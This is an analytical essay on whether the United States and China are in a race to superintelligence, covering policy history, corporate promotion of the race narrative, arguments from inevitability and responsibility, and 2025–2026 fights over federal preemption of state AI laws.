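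People also use "race" for more ordinary competition, and China and the United States plainly compete to sell chips and models and to put AI into factories and armies. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which circulated in 2025 and appeared in a book in 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the University of Cambridge, describes a race in a much stronger sense. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes two assumptions behind it, that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep or extend its lead indefinitely. A country could win the most customers without winning the race to superintelligence, but people often cite evidence of ordinary competition as proof of that race.

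### Ten years of plans and reports

In October 2016 the Obama administration published two reports on AI. In one, officials agreed with most experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. The other was a research plan with a chart showing that China had overtaken the United States in the number of journal articles mentioning deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI. Officials worried about keeping up in research but did not mention a race to general AI.

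China's State Council, its cabinet, issued its own plan in July 2017. The plan called AI a new focus of international competition, noted that the major developed countries were publishing AI strategies, and aimed to make China a world leader by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Analysts noticed similarities with the Obama reports. But Chinese leaders had also seen a more dramatic sign of American progress in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game played in China for more than two thousand years. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told The New York Times that the match made a deep impression on politicians.

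Americans reacted to the Chinese plan immediately. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the consultancy Booz Allen and a Washington think tank said in a sponsored magazine article that the United States stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Also in 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. China's published plan was to develop an AI industry, and nobody has since produced evidence of the secret programme Altman described.

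In 2018 Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The commission reported in 2021 that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans" and that the United States had to win the competition. It asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Chinese had already read American strategies, and the Americans were now citing the Chinese plan as a reason to make more plans of their own. Neither country had yet made superintelligence its official goal.

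In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Its official reasons were that China could use the chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. A few weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Some of the people who prepared the controls had thought about AGI for years. One of them, according to Transformer, was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and served on Schmidt's commission. But Transformer reports that the idea that AGI was close and would give whoever had it lasting dominance took hold in the administration only after ChatGPT was released that November. By January 2025 senior officials were telling Axios that everything they did on AI was meant to stop China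 from reaching AGI first.

The plainest official statement of the claim came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's long report offered hardly any evidence for this. If he is right, Congress received much the same claim that Altman had made seven years earlier, with little more evidence to support it.

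Donald Trump returned to office two months later, and in July 2025 his administration published an action plan called *Winning the Race*. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, but it mostly means a race to have the largest AI industry and set the world's standards. Several of Trump's advisers did not believe AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

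Chinese leaders have rarely mentioned AGI. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo told officials to take its development seriously and to guard against the risks. In August 2025, a month after Trump's plan, the State Council launched an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy, and the publication Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 has one cautious line about exploring "development paths" for general AI. These documents contain no Chinese reply to the American call for a Manhattan Project.

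### Who promoted the race, and what they got

Ó hÉigeartaigh compares the American account with the public evidence of what China is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His conclusion applies only to this strong version of the story, because China itself announced its ambition to lead the world in AI.

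In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed this up with *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of technology companies' part in the story. It traces what companies and investors said about China in hearings, advertisements and policy papers, what they wanted at the time, and what governments then did. One of the co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws on the study. The table below lists some of the article's cases, with a few outcomes added from the public record.

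| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 | It had an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in public money | An official thought it was a sales pitch, and the first billion came from Microsoft |
| Facebook, 2018 | American firms would "fall behind Chinese competitors" | Few limits on technologies such as facial recognition | Congress passed none |
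| Scale AI and Palantir, from about 2019 | It was outspending America and could "own AI" | A larger military AI budget | The Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both firms won large contracts |
| Anthropic, from 2024 | It could overtake America militarily if it built powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls | Biden tightened them and Trump loosened some |
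| OpenAI, 2025 | Its "autocratic" AI must not prevail | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, freedom to train on copyrighted work | Trump's plan backed the first two and left out the third |
| Nvidia, 2025 | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Permission to sell China more chips | Trump allowed sales of two more types |

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the practice as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The table gives her some support, but OpenAI didn't get the billions it sought in 2017. A bigger problem for any theory that the race narrative drives policy is that Anthropic used it to argue for withholding chips from China, while Nvidia used it to argue for selling them. Since the narrative can justify either policy, something else must have decided which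 one the government chose. One possible factor is the companies' access to each administration. The Trump officials who preferred sales had close ties to the investors and firms that wanted them, and several had worked for those firms.

A history like this also cannot show how much the Pentagon would have spent without the race narrative, since it was bound to take more interest in AI as the technology improved. The study is convincing evidence that people with money at stake promoted the narrative, but much weaker evidence that the narrative got them the money. Transformer also acknowledges that some of the people who promote the race sincerely fear China.

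The critics have connections too. Shakeel Hashim, one of the four co-authors, edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funds the journalism centre where the article's author works. The article discloses that the foundation funded two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's policy on China, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The article criticises that policy, so the funder does not seem to have dictated its conclusions. Ó hÉigeartaigh was warning about this rhetoric long before he reviewed the recent evidence. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage companies to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, but it also said the talk reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's announcement of its goals.

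### What China seems to want

The best evidence against a Chinese race to superintelligence is the lack of any sign that the Chinese government is bringing together the enormous number of chips it would need to get there first. Its economic planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, which every industry can use, rather than to a weapon that gives one country a sudden advantage. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time, and that the AI+ plan continues this approach. The Chinese term for AGI translates more naturally as "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese official who uses it may mean something more modest than Altman does.

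Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Most American AI companies are betting on larger language models and more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that this will work. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If they persuaded the government, China could spend heavily on AGI and still not be in the race that American officials have in mind.

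There is also evidence for a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive made it the company's main objective. That year Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. In January 2025 the Chinese government set up a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI companies, and it has put far more into making chips. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. Anyone can download many of these models, so even some American companies use them.

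These sums are large, but four American companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 alone. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total by spring 2026, while Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The small gap between American and Chinese models shows that Chinese companies can compete. It is weaker evidence of what the state wants, since a company can stay close behind by copying what works.

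Suppose an analyst starts by giving a 50% chance that China has a secret programme to build superintelligence, then sees that China's published plans don't mention one. If the plans would omit a real programme 70% of the time, and would contain no mention of one 95% of the time if none existed, the estimate falls only to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.475), or about 42%. The absence of the chips such a programme would need is stronger evidence. If outsiders would fail to notice a real programme's chips 20% of the time, and would see nothing 90% of the time if there were no programme, the estimate falls from 42% to about 14%.

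These numbers are invented, and the second step depends on how easily China could hide the chips. If it could use its companies' ordinary data centres, outsiders might miss the programme 60% of the time, and the estimate would fall only to about 33%. A programme that doesn't exist now could also start next year. Even so, people arguing about whether China is racing should give more attention to data centres than to the wording of plans, and most of the public argument is about the wording.

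China's attitude to American chips also suggests that it is not racing to superintelligence. In 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with the export rules. Many national security experts in Washington objected (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip and urged them to use domestic ones. A government that believed superintelligence was a few years away, and that the first country to build it would rule the world, would surely have taken every chip it could get. China seems to care more about not depending on the United States.

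Trump later let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 under certain conditions, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes as a sign that the American government has not consistently been racing to superintelligence either. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. That argument makes sense in a contest for market share, but not in a race for permanent dominance, where selling China the chips would help it win even if it discouraged China from making its own.

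### The case that the race is real

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over most AI research within a few years, which would make progress much faster. If progress became ten times faster, a country that reached this point three months before its rival would make two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. Aschenbrenner therefore thought a lead of only months could be decisive in war, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He wanted the United States to be well ahead by the time the Chinese government "woke up" to AGI, which he predicted it would, but he did not claim that it was already making the all-out effort he feared.

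Most of the evidence in the last section doesn't count against this version of the claim, because it depends little on China's present aims. Stalin had only a small atomic programme until August 1945, then started a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. An American official who judged his intentions from his 1944 budget would not have expected the Soviet Union to test a bomb in 1949. China already has the engineers, companies and power stations, so it could change course faster than the Soviet Union did.

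China's restraint may also be involuntary. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through industry suits a country with fewer advanced chips and less capital, and that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories. She offers this as a reason to doubt the race, but if a shortage of chips is holding China back, its current behavior is a poor guide to what it would do with more of them. In a debate on chip controls, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that money has never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips are (IT Brief New Zealand). If DeepSeek could buy all the chips it wanted, it might behave much more like OpenAI.

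Finally, Chinese and American companies may race each other to superintelligence for commercial reasons, even if their governments do not. Superintelligence could then arrive in either country without any political leader having chosen it, and the Chinese Communist Party might take control of a system it had never planned to build.

Aschenbrenner saw the fear of losing control of AI as another reason to hurry, because a country with a comfortable lead can "cash in" part of it, slowing down to make its systems safe without falling behind. This argument is reasonable and resembles Amodei's condition about China, but it depends on the leading country eventually choosing to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses doubt that the Trump administration would. Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest. Shortly after publishing his argument, he started an investment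 fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, that mostly buys shares in energy, chips and data centres.

The argument is weakest on what a lead would be worth. In the three-month example, the rival reaches the same point three months later and speeds up too, unless the leader has used those months to stop it. To stop it, the leader would have to turn new software into weapons, build them in large numbers and be willing to attack a nuclear power, all before the rival caught up or stole the model. The Lowy Institute article predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. That monopoly lasted four years, and the Americans did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union.

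There is little public evidence that China is already in an all-out race to superintelligence. It is quite plausible, though, that China could start one and might do so quickly. That possibility gives a very different reason for action, because American decisions can still influence a rival that has not yet decided whether to race.

### What the American government did in 2026

The White House reportedly postponed an executive order on AI oversight in May 2026 on the ground that it could harm American competitiveness. If the reports are right, this is one of the more direct cases of the race narrative changing a decision, since the order was apparently ready to issue. But an official who cites competitiveness could be worried about China, or could oppose the order because AI companies dislike it and give China as the more presentable reason.

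When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Trump answered that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would continue to. But a country that is ahead can delay somewhat and still win, which was Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a lead. Trump treated the lead as a reason never to slow down, and if being behind is also a reason to hurry, no fact about China could justify a pause. He did not say how large the lead was or what he would do with it. According to The New York Times, he thought AI needed no control beyond a smart president.

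Yet within two weeks his government agreed to talk to China about AI. The two governments had been considering official talks since the spring, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge. But at about the same time, Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on regulation, the head of a lobby group funded by Meta said that lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

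After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun calling the whole technology "super intelligence", so the American name does not mean that the two countries have agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people.

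By 11 November Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he told a US audience that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Nothing he described would limit what either country builds or let either check what the other is building.

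In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that before the warning channel could work, both countries would have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. He thought the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a cyberattack that accidentally shut down a hospital. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would do much less to reassure either side that the other was not racing, because a country can report every accident promptly and still develop AI as fast as it can.

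Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on anything. His point suggests that correcting a false story would not be enough. The two governments distrust each other over Taiwan, trade and much else, and would even without talk of AGI.

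### Has the story changed what China does?

The race narrative would fulfil itself only if it affected American policy and that policy pushed China towards superintelligence. There is reasonable evidence for the first step, at least after 2022, when officials said that fear of China getting to powerful AI first was guiding them.

The first part of the second step is well supported. China responded to the chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and by putting more money into making chips. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, the consultancy Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect" in which each American measure leads a cornered China to look for new ways to apply pressure, possibly over Taiwan.

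China wanted its own chip industry long before anyone in Washington was talking about AGI. It set up a national chip fund with about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second with 204 billion in 2019 and a third with 344 billion in 2024. The second was 47% larger than the first, and the third, the only one set up after the 2022 American export controls, was 69% larger than the second. This is consistent with a programme that was already growing and that the controls then accelerated. But three funds are too few to prove it, and the second may also have been partly a response to American pressure, since sanctions on the Chinese company Huawei had already begun. The United States might also have imposed the controls without the race narrative, since its official case for them was about weapons.

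Nobody has published evidence that China started, enlarged or sped up an effort to build superintelligence because Americans said such an effort was already under way. The most direct testimony about the race narrative's effect in China comes from Samm Sacks, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Trump's action plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. That is one unnamed person's impression, passed on by a critic of the narrative. But one would expect to hear of this effect first if the narrative were starting to fulfil itself, because it would weaken the people arguing for caution before it affected any budget.

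The timing so far doesn't support the idea that American talk has pushed China towards AGI. If it had, some change should have followed the call for a Manhattan Project in November 2024 or the action plan the next summer. Instead, China launched the AI+ initiative, which ignores AGI, and then included one hedged line about AGI in a five-year plan, three years after the Politburo had first raised the subject. Chinese leaders may have judged the Americans by what they did. A Chinese statement about AI policy followed within sixteen months of AlphaGo's win in 2016 and within five months of ChatGPT's success in 2022. If an American laboratory demonstrated something close to superintelligence, that would probably do far more to start a Chinese crash programme than speeches would.

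## How the claim shifts responsibility and narrows public choice

If China will build superintelligence whatever Americans do, nobody can fairly blame American companies for building it first, and voters have little left to decide except how fast to go. President Truman reasoned similarly when he approved work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. An inevitability claim can relieve people of responsibility and keep a decision away from the public even if it does not affect whether the technology is built.

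### Kemp's "Agents of Doom"

Luke Kemp, a researcher at CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, blames most catastrophic risk on a few powerful organisations, including arms manufacturers, fossil fuel companies and big technology companies. He calls them the "Agents of Doom". He traced all these dangers to "secretive, unchecked, power" in a BBC article quoted on CSER's website. In the interview *'Self-termination is most likely'*, he told the Guardian that "this is not about all of humanity creating these threats".

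Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, makes this case in most detail about climate change, which he considers a tragedy of the elite, not the public. Ten countries have produced more than 75% of all emissions. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest 1% of people accounted for 15% of emissions and the richest 10% for 52%. Fossil fuel companies also paid people to cast doubt on climate science, set up fake community groups and lobbied against new policies. In Kemp's view, ExxonMobil and others promoted the idea that "we are all to blame" to shift responsibility to consumers.

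His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) provides historical background for this argument. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he defines a "Goliath" as a society of hierarchies that those at the top enforce with violence. He thinks the first ones arose where rulers had three advantages: a crop such as grain that they could easily see, steal and store, weapons that a small group could monopolise, and land that their subjects could not easily leave. Data, nuclear weapons and mass surveillance now provide similar advantages. He argues that Goliaths get caught in arms races because they promote people who want status and dominance. In laboratory versions of these dilemmas, ordinary people tend to cooperate once the experimenters let them talk to each other.

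If Kemp is right, races come from certain institutions rather than human nature, and changing who makes the decisions could end them. He would give juries of randomly chosen citizens authority over the most powerful organisations. He is confident that such a jury would not have let Exxon bury its climate research in the 1980s, or let the army test the first atomic bomb in July 1945, when Germany was already out of the war and, he says, scientists could not rule out that the test would set fire to the atmosphere.

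The Exxon example is persuasive because the jurors would have shared the harm but not the profits. The Trinity test example is much less persuasive. Hans Bethe and other physicists had calculated well before the test that the bomb could not start a self-sustaining reaction in the air, and a jury would presumably have heard this from them. The jurors would also have known that the country was still fighting Japan. In August 1945, Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved of having used the bomb on Japanese cities.

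### What voters and consumers wanted

The podcast's host, Nate Hagens, compared oil companies to drug dealers and the rest of us to their customers. He cited surveys in which Americans and Europeans want cheap energy from every source, and said that millions of people would die if Exxon and Shell disappeared tomorrow. Kemp replied that nobody is asking for that, and cited other surveys in which people in rich countries and China want more action on climate change, and majorities in many countries want to ban killer robots.

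Both men could be right about the surveys, since people can want both climate action and cheap petrol, but a vote forces them to choose. Voters in Washington state rejected a carbon tax in 2016 by 59% to 41%, although oil companies had hardly campaigned against it (some environmental groups had). Two years later, they rejected a carbon fee by a similar margin after oil companies had spent about $30 million opposing it. Yet in 2024 they voted by 62% to 38% to keep a cap on emissions that the legislature had since introduced. These results are hard to explain by saying either that oil companies have fooled the public or that the public will never give up cheap fuel.

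Kemp's figures also support him less than he suggests. The countries with the largest historical emissions include China, India and the United States, which have about 40% of the world's people. Oxfam, which produced the estimates by income, put the richest 10% at about 630 million people, with incomes above about $38,000 a year. That group includes a large part of the electorate in every rich democracy. Elected politicians wanted dangerous technologies too. Congress pressed Eisenhower for more missiles, and Kennedy won the presidency after campaigning on a missile gap.

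People can buy a product without agreeing to its risks. Drivers who filled their cars in 1985 had not agreed that Exxon should play down what its scientists had found, and people who use a chatbot have not asked anyone to build a superintelligence. Kemp makes a strong case that a few organisations knew the most about the dangers and had the most power to act on them, but a weaker case that the public would have chosen differently.

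### How responsibility thins out

Within those organisations it can still be hard to find anyone who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who should answer for the result. Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were making. Its scientists could say that politicians would decide how to use the bomb, and Truman, who had been president for less than four months when it destroyed Hiroshima, could say that he had inherited it.

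Thompson held officials responsible for whatever they helped to cause, unless they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He did not want to blame only the person at the top, or everybody equally. He also did not think that saying someone else would have done the same was enough to excuse an official. A claim of inevitability combines the excuse that the speaker's action made no difference with the excuse that he could not have acted otherwise.

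The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people do harm without feeling that they have broken their own moral standards. For example, they attribute the decision to an authority, share the blame with a group, or compare what they are doing with something worse, as in "Better us than China". In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, participants chose the strength of electric shocks that they believed other people would receive. They chose stronger shocks when they thought the victims would get the average of three people's choices than when they thought they alone were deciding.

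A later experiment comes closer to the replaceability argument. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered people money to let a laboratory mouse die. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which would die if even one member took the money. People in groups were more likely to take the money, especially if they expected someone else to take it anyway.

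They were right to expect that a single refusal would almost never save the mice. If each of the other seven members has an even chance of taking the money, the chance that at least one of them does is more than 99%. All eight could therefore accurately offer this as an excuse, even though they could have saved the mice by refusing together.

Bandura's list describes how people live with a harmful decision, but an argument that eases someone's conscience may still be correct. Strauss offered Truman no evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb project, although the Soviet Union had one. To call his argument an evasion, we would need to show that he didn't care whether it was true.

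In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman described three standard objections to political reform: that it will make the problem worse (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger something valuable (jeopardy). He disliked the futility thesis partly because people declare a reform useless before anyone has had time to learn from its first mistakes. He also found a counterpart to it among progressives, who claim that history is on their side and that resistance is pointless. People who call AI unstoppable often make both arguments, saying that progress is certain and that laws against it are useless.

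Hirschman noticed that the futility and perversity arguments conflict, since a reform that changes nothing cannot also make things worse. Opponents of an AI pause sometimes say both that it would achieve nothing and that it would hand victory to China. These views are consistent only if they mean that a pause would change who builds the technology but not whether anyone does. That is a claim about China (R2 and R3 of the replaceability argument), which they ought to support with evidence.

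### Do people come to like what they think is coming?

An inevitability claim might also win public support directly, if people look for the good in whatever they think they can't avoid. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this idea in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 people and gave them different forecasts. Democrats and Republicans rated the other party's candidate as more desirable when the forecast made him likelier to win, and their own as less desirable when he seemed likely to lose. People with no party preference did not adjust their ratings. In a second study, students rated a change in tuition fees as more desirable when it seemed likelier, but only if the change was large.

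Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, that compared people's answers in the days just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans became less opposed to a ban on plastic water bottles. Smokers in Ontario remembered having smoked less in parks and on restaurant patios once the province banned smoking there. Americans took a more favourable view of Donald Trump's presidency once he was in office. They had all known the change was coming, but some of their opposition faded only when it happened. This suggests that releasing a product may do more to win people over than predicting it.

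Even a little doubt may reverse the effect. In an earlier experiment, Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told people about a plan to lower speed limits. Those who read that it would definitely happen liked the plan more than a comparison group did. Those who read that it would probably happen, with a small chance it would not, liked it less. If people react to AI in the same way, calling AI certain could weaken opposition, while calling it very likely could strengthen opposition.

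None of these studies was about AI, and public opinion on AI has moved in the opposite direction. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, when only 10% were more excited. During those years, AI companies were predicting AGI with growing confidence. Their predictions have not made Americans keen on AI, though concern might have risen further without them.

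### Whom the nuclear decisions left out

Most members of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was. The War Department hid the money under vague headings such as "expediting production". In 1943 Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into waste, asked about a large plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the matter. In 1944 Stimson and his colleagues told seven congressional leaders about the bomb, and these leaders helped get the money approved without telling other members what it was for. Truman learned what the plant was for only when he became president.

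The wartime government had a reason for secrecy, since it thought it was competing with Germany. By 1949 the United States was at peace, but its officials still debated the hydrogen bomb in secret. Most Americans first had a chance to hear of the bomb that November, when Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned it on television while arguing for tighter secrecy. A few days earlier, Oppenheimer's committee had recommended declassifying enough about the weapon for a public statement of policy. Truman instead tried to stop further leaks, and announced his decision in January.

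This secrecy kept information from American citizens more than from Moscow. The atomic energy commissioners had told Truman that the Russians already knew the ideas behind the weapon. Even after the announcement, the commission had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because they contained an article by Bethe, who opposed the bomb and believed he had used only public information.

An open debate might well have ended in the same decision, since polls in early 1950 found that most Americans wanted the hydrogen bomb. The secret debate also does not fit Kemp's picture of reckless insiders and a cautious public, because the appointed scientists opposed a crash programme and McMahon, an elected senator, was among those who pushed hardest for one. But an open debate would have let Fermi and Rabi explain their idea of a joint pledge, which someone might then have turned into a proposal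 for a test ban.

### The attempts to override state AI laws

American states have recently faced efforts to exclude them from regulating AI. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have written many of the rules. In 2025, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, according to a count by the technology trade association CCIA in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters of a federal override often say these laws will make America lose the race with China. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, points out that companies had already used the race to argue against a federal privacy law and a set of antitrust reforms.

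On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, except for laws that impose criminal penalties (IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators had opposed it. Senator Ted Cruz, its main defender, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. He named China among those who had "hated the moratorium" (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

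In November, Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Trump backed the attempt on social media, claiming that AI investment had made the American economy the "hottest" in the world (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025) and warning that a "patchwork" of state rules would make the country less competitive (Fisher Phillips, *Congress again drops bid to block state AI laws*). Congress left out the measure, which would have overridden most state AI laws without putting any federal rules in their place (Axios, *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, 2025).

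Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. The order begins with the claim that American leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains". It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

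Pressure from Washington may have worked without any such power. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then challenged a sitting senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In May Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's xAI. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, because the governor had doubted the law since signing it in 2024.

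Congress has been moving towards a narrower override of state AI laws. The framework the White House sent it in March 2026 would have shielded AI developers from some lawsuits, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that a lack of consensus could doom it. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of the largest models. It would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

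The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At the start of December 2026, no federal statute yet overrode state AI laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year.

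A federal override of state laws can be democratic, since voters elect Congress too. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, reasonably complains that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. CCIA's estimate that an override would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is less convincing, because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption it assumes. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to Washington and let states deal with fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. These disputes are about which elected body should decide, whereas the 2025 proposals would have stopped the states from deciding without committing Congress to decide anything.

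The race argument did badly when legislators voted on the ban directly. The House passed the ban by one vote as part of a much larger bill, but when the Senate voted on it separately, almost no senators supported it.

### Democracy or guardianship

Plato thought that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should rule, an idea that the political scientist Robert Dahl called guardianship. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl argued that Americans had in practice handed nuclear decisions to guardians, though they had never agreed to this. He accepted that experts know far more than voters about how the weapons work. But whether to risk millions of lives to protect an ally is a moral question, which neither physicists nor generals are specially trained to answer. In Dahl's view, a democracy can delegate decisions to experts as long as it can take those decisions back.

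Claiming that a technology is inevitable strengthens the case for leaving decisions about it to experts. If a country has to build the technology, the remaining questions are how to do it quickly and safely, and those look like questions for engineers.

There is a serious case for secrecy and speed. An open debate in 1942 would have revealed to Germany that the Americans thought a bomb was possible. Publishing everything that evaluators learn about an AI system's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone make them. Legislatures are also slow, while AI agents can break into a company within days. Fiefia himself objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and the same objection could apply to a law that takes three years to pass.

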